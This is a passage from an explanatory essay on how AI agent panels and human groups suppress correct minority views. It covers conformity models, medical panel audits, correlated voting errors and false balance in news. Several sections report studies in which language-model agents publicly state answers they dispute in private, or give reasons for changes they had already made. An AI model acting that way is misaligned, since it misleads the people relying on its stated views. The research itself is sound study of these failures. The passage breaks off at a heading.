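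- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately as well with probability a, the internalization rate.
- With probability 1 − c, it states its own answer. It then reconsiders with probability ρd, where d is the share of visible answers that differ from its own and ρ is the chance of reconsidering when all of them do. An agent that reconsiders reaches the correct answer with probability r.

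Members of the majority can also reconsider when they see someone disagree, which is how a correct minority persuades them. The net correction rate, γ, is the rate of changes to the correct answer, ρr, minus the rate of changes away from it, ρ(1 − r), which gives γ = ρ(2r − 1).

Suppose that 100 agents in a very large group have the correct answer and everyone else has the same wrong one. Let a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which makes γ = 0.6. If c = 0.3, 30 of the 100 withhold their answer, and 15 of those then accept the wrong one. The other 70 speak up. Their dissent leads 56 other agents to switch to the correct answer, while 14 of the speakers switch to the wrong one, a net gain of 42. The correct minority grows from 100 to 127.

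If c = 0.8, 80 agents withhold their answer and 40 of them come to accept the wrong one. The remaining 20 speak up and produce a net gain of only 12, so the minority shrinks to 72. In general, each round multiplies the minority by

Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows when Λ is above 1, which means that the gains from speaking up, (1 − c)γ, exceed the losses from internalization, ca. The two are equal at the critical withholding rate:

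c* = γ / (γ + a) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

This calculation omits the one-round delay before a newly convinced agent states its answer. Including it changes the long-run growth factors from 1.27 and 0.72 to about 1.18 and 0.77, but the threshold stays the same.

The formula shows why withholding and internalization cause different harms. If agents never internalized what they said (a = 0), c* would be 1, and a correct minority could recover unless every member withheld its answer. If reconsidering were no better than a coin toss (r = 0.5), γ would be 0 and speaking up would not help. Above c*, a group can reach the correct answer only if enough members start with it.

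### Private answers from AI agents

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models on a hidden-profile task in which five agents played a hiring panel. A shared briefing listed three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger, but the agents' private notes together favored the stronger. In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could show the panel one of its notes.

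The researchers asked for the private answers in a separate request, which gave the agent the same information and added, "This response is private and is never shown to anyone on the panel." The agent did not see the public statement it was about to make. The researchers kept the requests separate because a model that gives both answers in one reply tends to match its private answer to the public one it has just given.

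The paper does not claim that the private answer is what a model believes. Its withholding rate also covers more than withheld disagreement. It counts every case in which an agent's previous private answer opposed the majority and its next public answer agreed with the majority, even if new evidence had persuaded the agent. When the reasoning models publicly joined the majority, their private answers had usually changed too.

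Instructions changed how often agents went along with the majority. Withholding was lowest when agents were told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". It was highest when they were told to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and that they would be evaluated on cohesion as well as correctness. The further withholding rose above a team's own critical rate, the smaller the gain in the majority answer's accuracy from before discussion to after. The reasoning models stayed above their critical rates even when told to be honest, because they internalized the majority's answer so often.

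Switching reasoning off increased the gain in all six models tested, although one could only be set to its lowest reasoning level. Withholding did not change consistently, but most models became less likely to adopt the majority's answer in private. Reasoning models tended to disclose notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that does not reason before answering, showed the panel the decisive evidence more often but made worse use of it. The hiring task only requires counting points, so the result is not a good reason to switch reasoning off for difficult problems.

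To check that withholding private answers itself reduced the gain, the researchers replaced the agents' public answers in four models. The gain almost disappeared when they substituted the majority's answer. Substituting each agent's private answer raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers already matched. Asking agents to be candid is therefore unlikely to help much if they have already changed their private answers.

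The model did less well on questions that required agents to combine several documents. The estimated γ was negative for these questions, so the model predicted that teams would not recover from a wrong start, but discussion still improved their answers. The model does not account for teams recovering by using disclosed documents, which stayed visible to every agent. The logs also give only limited support to the assumption that dissent causes reconsideration, because only a minority of settings showed agents reconsidering in proportion to the dissent they saw.

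Other experiments suggest that social roles can lead agents to give different answers in public and in private, even when they aren't instructed to agree. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) describes pairs of agents discussing decisions such as whether to submit a research paper. Each agent gave a public answer and an off-the-record one. The two answers differed about 3% of the time at baseline and roughly 40% of the time when an agent could lose something by disagreeing, such as a sponsor's support. The rate varied widely by model, from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

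When agents withhold disagreement, even a majority view can be hidden. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, set up discussions among 20 agents, 16 of which were instructed to oppose a policy in private. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public. A faithful summary of such a discussion could report broad support for a policy that four fifths of the agents opposed.

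YS had told the opponents that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support the policy. Without those two prompts, the rate was still 52% to 92%. The exact rates are uncertain because the statements were classified by a keyword search that matched human judgments 82% of the time. One open dissenter helped Asch's students a great deal but rarely helped here. In seven of the eight models, such a dissenter caused a large rise in stated opposition in at most about a quarter of the discussions.

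### Majority pressure during a debate

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied majority pressure using logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. Teams, usually of three agents, discussed one character at a time, and each agent could then revise its answer. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with the weakest model.

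This difference probably arises partly because majorities are more often wrong about the harder characters. Debate also helped overall, raising the share of four-character puzzles that teams solved completely from 17% to 69%. Because of majority pressure, agents seldom overturned a wrong majority, but these reversals were the changes most strongly associated with better final answers.

A changed answer in the transcript does not show that another agent caused the change. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took exam questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. About 37% of the answers changed anyway. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to another agent's answer when the researchers showed the agents what the others had chosen. Some of these changes corrected errors and others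 introduced them.

The reasons an agent gives for changing its answer are not reliable evidence either. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. For one Qwen model, 65% of the changes during debate were already in place at that point, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. For a Llama model, the figures were 52% and 35%. In such cases, an agent that writes "your second argument convinced me" may be giving a reason for a choice it had already made.

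### Traces of the original answer inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can sometimes find information that the agent no longer states. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked an agent questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The agent answered first alone, then again after three scripted agents had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody had mentioned Spain, so a sign of "Spain" in the activations of an agent that now answered "Rome" would suggest that the model was still working out the premise of its original answer.

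The researchers looked for such signs with the Jacobian lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model into a ranking of the words it is poised to produce. Their score was how often the original country or city ranked in the top 100, minus how often an unrelated one did. They repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden, in case the model was working backward from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace score, visible | Trace score, hidden |
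|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The trace scores cover only agents that gave in. With the first answer hidden, all four models still showed a trace, so they could compute the premise from the question alone. Seeing the first answer helped three of the models resist the majority, the smaller Qwen model most of all, but it made Llama give in more often. Developers would therefore have to test this on their own models.

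A trace does not establish that the agent privately disagrees. When the researchers strengthened the activation pattern for the original country or city, the smaller Qwen model returned to its first answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated pattern. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama. A missing trace does not prove that the agent really changed its mind either. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the trace almost vanished in three of the four models.

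The experiment used short facts that the models already knew, and its scripted opponents repeated the same sentence. In the first round of unscripted debates, for all four models, choosing the answer with the most support in the agents' activations was no more accurate than counting their stated answers. Ni and Zou's method may give a warning sign to developers who can inspect their models, but a summarizer that has only the text cannot use it.

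### What a summarizer can recover from a transcript

A summarizer with the full transcript can report which answers the agents stated, when they changed them, what evidence they disclosed and which objections nobody answered. It cannot recover a note that no agent disclosed or a disagreement that no agent stated. It also can't reliably tell whether an agent changed its answer because of a good argument, the size of the majority or something unrelated to the discussion.

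Even the first round of a transcript may not show what the agents would have said on their own. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied debates in which one strong agent and two weaker ones spoke in turn. Only the first speaker's opening answer was independent, because every later speaker had already read an earlier answer. When the strong agent spoke last, it had less influence and the team was less accurate. The researchers had to question each agent separately to find out what it thought before the discussion.

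Developers can do the same with one extra request per agent, and the answers may contain information that is later lost in the discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared teams of ten agents that debated difficult math problems with teams whose members checked their work alone. For one model, there were 100 problems that the agents solved alone but got wrong in debate. In 96 of them, at least one agent had the correct answer in the first round.

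The summarizer needs both the first and final answers, along with each agent's initial reasons and evidence. First answers should not simply replace final ones. In a hidden-profile task, most agents start out wrong because they have not yet seen each other's facts. Hao and colleagues also found that an answer given in isolation may change for no clear reason, and copies of the same model can share a mistake from the start.

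If the ten engineers at the dam were AI agents, a summary based only on their last round might read, "All ten agents put the chance of failure at about 1%." A summary that also used their first answers could read, "Two of the ten agents first put the chance at 40% because of seepage under the east side. Both later accepted 1%, but nobody explained the seepage." The director still wouldn't know why the two agents changed their answers, but would know to send someone to look at the east side.

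## AI panels that outvote a correct minority

An agent can defend its answer through every round of discussion and still be overruled at the synthesis step, when a vote or another agent reduces the panel's answers to one. Researchers have examined this step closely in medicine, where developers build panels that imitate a hospital case conference. One agent plays a radiologist, another a surgeon, and a coordinating agent combines their opinions into a diagnosis.

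### An audit of six medical systems

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent systems on exam questions, research abstracts and medical images. They ran each system on 100 questions from each of six datasets, once with each of four language models, for a total of 14,400 cases. Within a case, one model played every role, so a "radiologist" and a "surgeon" differed only in their instructions.

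On average, the panels were no more accurate than a model working alone. Across the published results for all six datasets, single models answered 73.7% of questions correctly, while the six panel systems scored between 70.2% and 74.3%. Three of the six did worse than the single models.

The researchers had a model describe the errors in 720 panel transcripts, and two clinical experts sorted the descriptions into ten failure types. In two of them, agents invent findings or ignore the image when they first read the case. Four others occur during discussion: the roles don't fit the case, supposed specialists give generic answers, agents repeat themselves, or they leave conflicts unresolved. In 98.42% of the cases checked for repetition, an agent restated earlier views without re-examining the evidence, so another round of discussion seldom produced a fresh assessment.

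The last four types occur when the system combines the answers. Gemini 3 Flash, used as an automated auditor, looked for all ten types at set points in each case. Physicians then checked a sample of its decisions, including, for each type, 20 steps it had flagged and 20 it had not.

| Failure at the synthesis step | Share of audited cases | Flags that physicians confirmed | Failures missed in 20 unflagged steps |
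|---|---|---|---|
| Authority bias: accepting a claim because of who made it | 28.76% | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| Changing the answer between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 of 20 | 1 |
| Neglecting contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.48% | 17 of 20 | 1 |
| Suppressing a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 | 0 |

Three physicians judged each step, and their majority answer was the standard for assessing the auditor. They often disagreed about these failures, so that standard was uncertain. Across all ten types of failure, the auditor raised 48 false alarms and missed 6 failures in 400 decisions. The auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the models under audit, and it may have flagged too few failures in its own reasoning.

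The figure for suppressed minorities covers 10,056 cases, because one system only counts votes and another sends easy questions to a single agent. The auditor flagged 5.1% of these cases, but if 14 in 20 flags are right, the true rate is closer to 3.6%. The auditor may also have missed some failures, since 20 unflagged steps are too few to rule out a small miss rate. If it missed failures in 2% of the roughly 9,500 unflagged cases, the total would rise to about 5.5%.

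In most of these cases the agents agreed or the majority was right, so there was no correct minority to suppress. The 5.11% is a share of all the cases, and the systems probably lost a much higher share of the correct minorities.

The failures were more common in later rounds. The auditor found a suppressed correct minority in less than 4% of first-round syntheses, but in 17% to 19% of those in the second and third rounds. Authority bias rose from 35% in the first round to 69% in the third. However, the systems that produced later syntheses held another round only if the agents had not yet agreed. The number of syntheses fell from about 4,800 in the first round to 310 in the second and 96 in the third. The later rounds therefore consist mostly of disputed cases, and the increase does not show that longer discussions make the coordinating agent worse.

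### A correct radiologist and a unanimous mistake

In one case, three AI agents had to decide whether a brain scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The radiology agent correctly answered that it did, and mentioned possible pressure on the surrounding tissue. The cardiology and internal medicine agents called the ventricles normal. The coordinating agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but it chose "normal" because two of the three supported that answer.

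The correct observation was in the coordinating agent's input, so nothing had to be recovered from a model's hidden reasoning. A sentence such as "The radiology agent saw enlarged ventricles, but the other two did not" would have given a doctor a reason to look at the scan again.

In another case, three agents had to decide whether an image of an enlarged spleen with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) showed either hepatitis B or liver cancer. All three said yes, relying on the general association between these conditions, but the dataset's answer was no. The auditor recorded no suppressed minority because no agent had disagreed. A faithful summary of everyone's views would have repeated the mistake, as with the intelligence estimate's claim that Iraq had chemical weapons.

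Agents can also choose the same answer for conflicting reasons. When asked which lymph nodes count as distant in esophageal cancer, three agents picked the same wrong option but used incompatible rules for classifying the nodes. The coordinating agent reported that all three agreed and treated the differences as terminology. A doctor who saw only the three-to-none vote would have had more confidence in the answer than one who compared the reasons.

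### Expert labels

The coordinating agent would have been right to side with the radiology agent on the brain scan, but the radiology agent's title alone would not have been a good enough reason. In the audit, authority bias means accepting a claim because of the speaker's role, or because the answer is long and technical, without checking it against the case. On a pelvic scan, for example, the coordinating agent followed the radiology agent against two others without checking the image. The auditor found this bias in 41% to 48% of cases in the three image datasets and in 8% to 25% in the three text datasets.

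An expert title is useful evidence when it reflects real knowledge, as it did for the Energy Department in the dispute about centrifuges, but when one model plays every role, the title is only part of the model's instructions.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured how expert labels affect a single model that reconsiders its answer. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt containing the evidence. After the model answered, they told it that either another assistant or an assistant specialized in the field disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant had no label and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

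Changing an answer helps if the answer was wrong, but an accurate model has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones to spoil. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, then changes 5% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones (invented figures). It loses 45 correct answers and gains 20, even though it was four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. If a is the share of answers that were correct at first, revision raises accuracy only when

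rate of changing wrong answers / rate of changing correct answers > a / (1 − a)

At 90% initial accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 9. When an expert disagreed, all five models in the main test fell short of their thresholds, and their accuracy dropped by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

Much of this harm came from the disagreement itself rather than the expert label. The label made four of the five models change more answers than anonymous disagreement did, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4. Tang and Lin isolated the label's effect best in a smaller test where the anonymous source and the expert gave identical arguments. The label still raised the share of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models, and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones.

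The newer models differed widely. When the other assistant was described as an expert and disagreed without giving an argument, GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy fell by 8.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost no accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers under the original description of the expert, but only 1.4% when the description added "but they may be wrong".

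These models were revising their own answers, which is not quite the same as combining a panel's answers. But a developer could run a similar test on a coordinating agent by swapping the role labels while keeping the arguments the same. If the diagnosis changes, the agent is responding to the role labels.

### Why voting needs independent errors

Counting votes avoids the problem of titles, and the jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, seems to justify it. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

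With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together these give

3p² − 2p³

If each voter is right 70% of the time and one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely, the majority is right 78.4% of the time on a panel of three and about 90% on a panel of nine. If all the voters make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, whatever the panel's size.

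Language models often make the same mistakes. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, attribute this to similar training texts, training methods and designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

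A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many independent voters a panel is worth. If N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between their being right, then

effective number of voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, three agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent voters, and 100 agents to about 3.3. Adding more agents can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

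In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies made predictions about stocks, and the correlation between them was 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. If their errors had been independent, their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, which is about the accuracy for a single model that the formula for three independent voters implies from the 64.9% figure.

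Some correlation between judges' errors is unavoidable because hard questions are hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) therefore compares a panel of AI judges with a panel of simulated judges that have the same error rates at each level of difficulty but err independently. Any gap in accuracy between the two panels comes from mistakes the AI judges share for reasons other than difficulty.

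If two agents nearly always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds little evidence, so a two-to-one split is closer to one against one. Larger panels may also be worse for a correct minority. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the group overrode an initially correct minority and ended with a wrong answer in 11.37% of cases with three agents and 17.70% with seven. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.87% of cases with three agents and 2.50% with seven.

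### Overturning the vote automatically

He et al. measured how often a vote defeats a correct minority, then tried to reverse those votes. Their three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents first independently answered 1,754 questions about science, math, common sense and language, then debated for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right in 175 of these splits, or about one in four. The share was highest for common-sense questions, at 47%, and lowest for puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, at 14%.

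The majority vote was right on 74.3% of the questions. Overturning it in only those 175 splits would have raised accuracy to 84.3%. Always siding with the minority would have done more harm than good, because it would have replaced 511 majority answers to correct 175.

The researchers trained a small classifier, rather than a language model, to decide when to overturn a vote. It uses 22 features of the debate to estimate the chance that the minority is right. These include how often agents changed their answers, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and how much support each side's reasoning received. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features, such as scores for the quality of each side's reasoning, but removing those eight reduced the benefit only slightly.

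| Method | Votes overturned correctly | Votes overturned wrongly | Correct minorities recovered | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | 22.3% | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 40.0% | −1.37 points |
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | 100% | −19.16 points |

The classifier's gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers set a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they used to measure the gain, and one benchmark had only 33 splits. A single threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen afterward, gave a gain of 1.08 points. Setting the thresholds also requires questions with known answers, which a panel advising on a new problem may not have.

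When GPT-4o judged the debates after reading them in full, it made accuracy worse. The researchers blame blind spots that it shares with the debating models. This is plausible, but they tested only one judge, a model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better. GPT-4o was better than chance at choosing which majorities to overturn, since the minority was right in 43% of the splits it overturned, compared with 25.5% of all splits. Accuracy still fell because overturning votes raises accuracy only if more than half of the changes are correct.

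Automatic correction worked best in math, where a reader can check each step. On grade-school math problems, the classifier recovered 11 of 16 correct minorities and made no mistakes. On common-sense questions, it recovered only 3 of 54. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting how many agents gave each answer. But many disagreements that officials have to settle resemble the common-sense questions, because nobody can work through them line by line.

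### Showing the split to a person

Even with the classifier, 136 of the 175 correct minorities would have lost the vote, and a decision maker who received only the winning answers would not have known about them. Reporting every split would have shown a reader all 175, along with 511 splits in which the minority's answer was no better than the majority's. Neither the medical audit nor He and colleagues' experiment tested whether people would then choose the right side.

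When there are too many split votes for a person to read, a model could help choose which ones the person sees first. GPT-4o overturned 164 votes. The minority was correct in 70 of them, and in the other 94 GPT-4o rejected a correct answer. If it had sent all 164 to a person instead, those 94 mistakes would have added some reading time without losing the correct answers.

The number of votes that should trigger a review also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a method for setting this number when wrongly accepting something and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. A hospital might ask a doctor to recheck a scan whenever one agent in three reports bleeding, but require more agreement before the system recommends surgery. The same reasoning applies to lowering the reservoir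 because two engineers warned of a problem.

Reporting splits does not help when no agent dissents. In He and colleagues' experiment, the system would still have answered 15.7% of the questions wrong even if it had sided with every correct minority. Their published totals imply that when all three agents agreed, they were right only about 74% of the time, no more often than the majority was right in a split. The true figure is higher if both sides were wrong in some of the 511 other splits. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous recommendation from such a panel as a preliminary hypothesis and to check it against the patient's records and scans.

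## False balance: when showing a minority view misleads

In 511 of the 686 split votes in He and colleagues' experiment, the minority's answer was no better than the majority's. The most serious objection to preserving dissent is that readers may give such minorities too much weight, even when a summary accurately states how few people agree with them. A summary that includes the dissent would then leave a decision maker worse informed than one that gives only the majority's conclusion.

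This mistake can be expensive. In the dam example, the director had reason to spend 1 million on lowering the reservoir once she gave the 40% estimate a little over a tenth of the weight. Suppose instead that the two engineers had never visited the dam and were guessing, and that the real chance of failure was 1%. Lowering the reservoir would then prevent an expected loss of only 0.2 million, so listening to them would cost the authority a net 0.8 million.

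### Two comments beside an exact count

*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether an exact count protects readers from this error. In three of the experiments, Americans recruited online estimated the overall review scores, from 0 to 100, of ten unnamed films. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and disagreed about the other five. All participants saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. One group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labeled as such.

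People who read the excerpts gave good and mediocre films more similar scores. The effect was small in the first experiment, where the average gap was 34.3 points with the excerpts and 35.4 without them. In the third, where people had to rate each excerpt before scoring the film, the gap was 30.5 points with the excerpts and 35.1 without them. People who read the opposing excerpts also rated the critics' general agreement about one standard deviation lower. They may partly have been describing the excerpts they had just read, since the questions asked whether "the reviews" of a film often disagreed.

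A fourth experiment used statements that a University of Chicago panel of economists had given opinions on. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, shows the approximate chance that two randomly chosen panel members hold the same opinion.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Two members match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
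| Surge pricing for taxis benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw one statement and the percentages. Some also read a comment from an economist on each side. The comments hardly changed how much agreement people saw on the two divisive statements, but clearly lowered it on the other two. They also made people less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

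The content of the comments does not explain this well. The economist who disagreed about surge pricing wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." A careful reader could have concluded that the panel agreed on the policy even more than the percentages suggested. But averaged across the two high-consensus statements, readers moved toward seeing less agreement.

Koehler's participants did a short task for 25 cents, and officials with time to study a report might do better. Both groups knew from the counts that a minority existed. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against pairing one quotation from each side than against reporting that a minority exists. Koehler suggests testing whether readers would judge more accurately if each side's share of the comments matched its share of the experts.

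### Newspapers and climate change

The best-known case is American press coverage of global warming. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 articles that four leading newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether people were contributing to the warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, an approach the researchers considered closest to the science. Most articles from 1988 and 1989 also emphasized the human contribution, but balanced coverage became common in 1990, as a small group of skeptics began to get more attention.

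Reporters often lack the time or expertise to decide which scientist is right, so they present the range of claims and let the audience judge. Dunwoody, who studies science journalism, argues that audiences instead conclude that "no one knows what's true". An AI summarizer told to stay neutral could easily produce the same effect.

*Balance as bias* also counted balanced coverage of what to do about warming as a distortion, and found it in 78% of the 367 articles on that question. Two posts on the blog Inkstain criticized the analysis. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited surveys showing that the American public largely accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. Inkstain (2008) agreed that false balance was a problem, but objected that the study had confused what the science says with what people ought to do. This objection seems right. Physics can't establish whether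 a government should prefer mandatory limits to voluntary ones, so a newspaper that describes both may be reporting a real disagreement about values. The study also measured only what newspapers printed, not what their readers came to believe.

### Stating the weight of the evidence

Dunwoody recommends that journalists describe the competing views and also report where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted similar guidance. According to Koehler's review of earlier experiments, including this information reduces the effect of false balance, but vague statements, such as calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees", don't remove it entirely. In an experiment on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, a numerical statement offset the effect of false balance on readers' beliefs better when it came with a photograph of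 one or more scientists from the majority.

The evidence that false balance misleads readers is mixed. In one experiment that Koehler cites, adding a disagreeing expert's comments to a news story had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In a second, conflicting articles made readers less certain about one issue and more certain about another. But Northwestern University (2022) reported that its researchers found that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change.

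Changing what people believe about the climate is harder than correcting what they think scientists believe. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* (Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2016) found that Americans greatly underestimated the scientific agreement. Telling them its actual extent made them more likely to believe that people were causing climate change, but did not change their views on policy. Bolsen and Druckman (2016) tested a similar message on a nationally representative American sample and found no effect on support for climate policies and a backfire among politically sophisticated Republicans, according to *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*. That paper reanalyzes the data from an earlier experiment with such messages and cites a partial replication of it, in which the messages did not influence beliefs about climate change.

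These failures matter less for a summarizer than for a campaigner. An official who reads that 97 of 100 specialists agree, and still sides with the other three, has at least understood how opinion is divided. The count may even be more convincing than a claim of unanimity, because three open dissenters suggest that the other 97 were free to disagree.

### Why a head count can mislead

A count of experts is good evidence only if each of them adds some. Suppose that nine generalists disagree with one specialist on a yes-or-no question, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The generalists are each right 55% of the time on such questions and the specialist 90% of the time (invented figures). If their errors are independent, a source who is right with probability p contributes odds of p / (1 − p) in favor of its answer, and the odds of sources that agree multiply:

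nine generalists: (0.55 / 0.45)⁹ ≈ 6.1

one specialist: 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

The probability that the specialist is right is 9 / (9 + 6.1), or about 60%. If the nine generalists all relied on one dataset and were right or wrong together, they would count as a single source with odds of about 1.2, and that probability would rise to 88%. Correlated errors weaken the evidence from a majority of AI agents in the same way.

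The calculation can also favor the majority. If the generalists were independent and each right 60% of the time instead of 55%, their combined odds would be about 38 to 1, and they would have an 81% chance of being right. A summarizer will rarely know anyone's accuracy to within five percentage points, so it can't use this calculation to decide which side is right. It can still report who has relevant expertise and which sources used the same data.

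Organized groups can also deliberately inflate how often a view appears. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a 1998 plan by American industry opponents of climate action to "recruit a cadre of scientists" and train them in public relations. Its drafters proposed a media budget of $600,000 and wanted to measure success partly by the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Such a campaign can make a small minority look large to anyone who counts quotations. In a public consultation, 500 copies of one letter may show that 500 people care about the result, but they contain only one argument.

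### Four ways to divide the space

Suppose the water authority consults ten more engineers, for a total of 20. Seventeen expect the dam to hold, all relying on the same stability calculation. The two who saw seepage still expect a failure. The last engineer expects a failure too, but only because a dam of a different design once collapsed nearby. The summarizer has 240 words for the three views.

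The table shows how four rules would divide the words. The third rule uses an independent reviewer's judgment that the calculation deserves 50% of the space, the seepage 45% and the comparison with the other dam 5%. The fourth rule gives each view 40 words and divides the remaining 120 in proportion to the number of people who hold each view.

| Rule | Dam will hold (17) | Seepage (2) | Other dam collapsed (1) |
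|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 80 words | 80 words | 80 words |
| Head count | 204 words | 24 words | 12 words |
| Strength of evidence | 120 words | 108 words | 12 words |
| Guaranteed minimum | 142 words | 52 words | 46 words |

Giving each view equal space gives two thirds of the summary to three engineers out of 20, and a third to the weakest argument. The split also depends on how the summarizer groups the views, since each side would get 120 words if she combined the two reasons for expecting a failure. The rule works better for a dispute between a few recognized parties who are each entitled to a hearing, such as two towns that share a river.

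Dividing the space by head count suits disagreements about values, where one person's preference should usually count as much as another's. If 17 residents want the reservoir full and three want it lower, a summary that gives most of its space to the 17 represents the residents fairly. The proportional guarantees in generative social choice follow the same principle. But in the engineers' case, dividing by head count leaves 24 words for the one observation that could change the decision.

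For a question of fact, the best rule is to give each view space according to the strength of its evidence, if someone competent can judge that. But the summarizer may share the majority's mistake. The CIA considered its evidence about the aluminum tubes strong, so under this rule it would have given the Energy Department's objection little space. In the dam example, a reviewer who trusted the stability calculation might think the seepage unimportant and mention it in only a few words.

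A guaranteed minimum protects against that error, so it suits factual questions on which the summarizer can't judge the evidence and missing a correct minority would be harmful. The Habermas Machine's revised statements were closer to this rule than to a head count, because they gave minority opinions more than proportional weight after critiques. The rule's weakness is that it also gives space to irrelevant points. In the last column, the comparison with another dam gets almost as much space as the seepage. Before guaranteeing a view space, the authority could require a reason that someone can check, much as the climate panel requires "significant scientific or technical support". An engineer could check the seepage by visiting the dam, and could reject the comparison by looking up the other dam's design.

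Most decisions involve both kinds of disagreement, so a single rule won't fit the whole summary. The director's summary could weight the engineers' views by their evidence and the residents' preferences by how many people hold them. Whichever rule applies, the length given to a view doesn't show how many people hold it, so a summary with 108 words on the seepage still has to state that two engineers out of 20 reported it.

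### What developers tell their models

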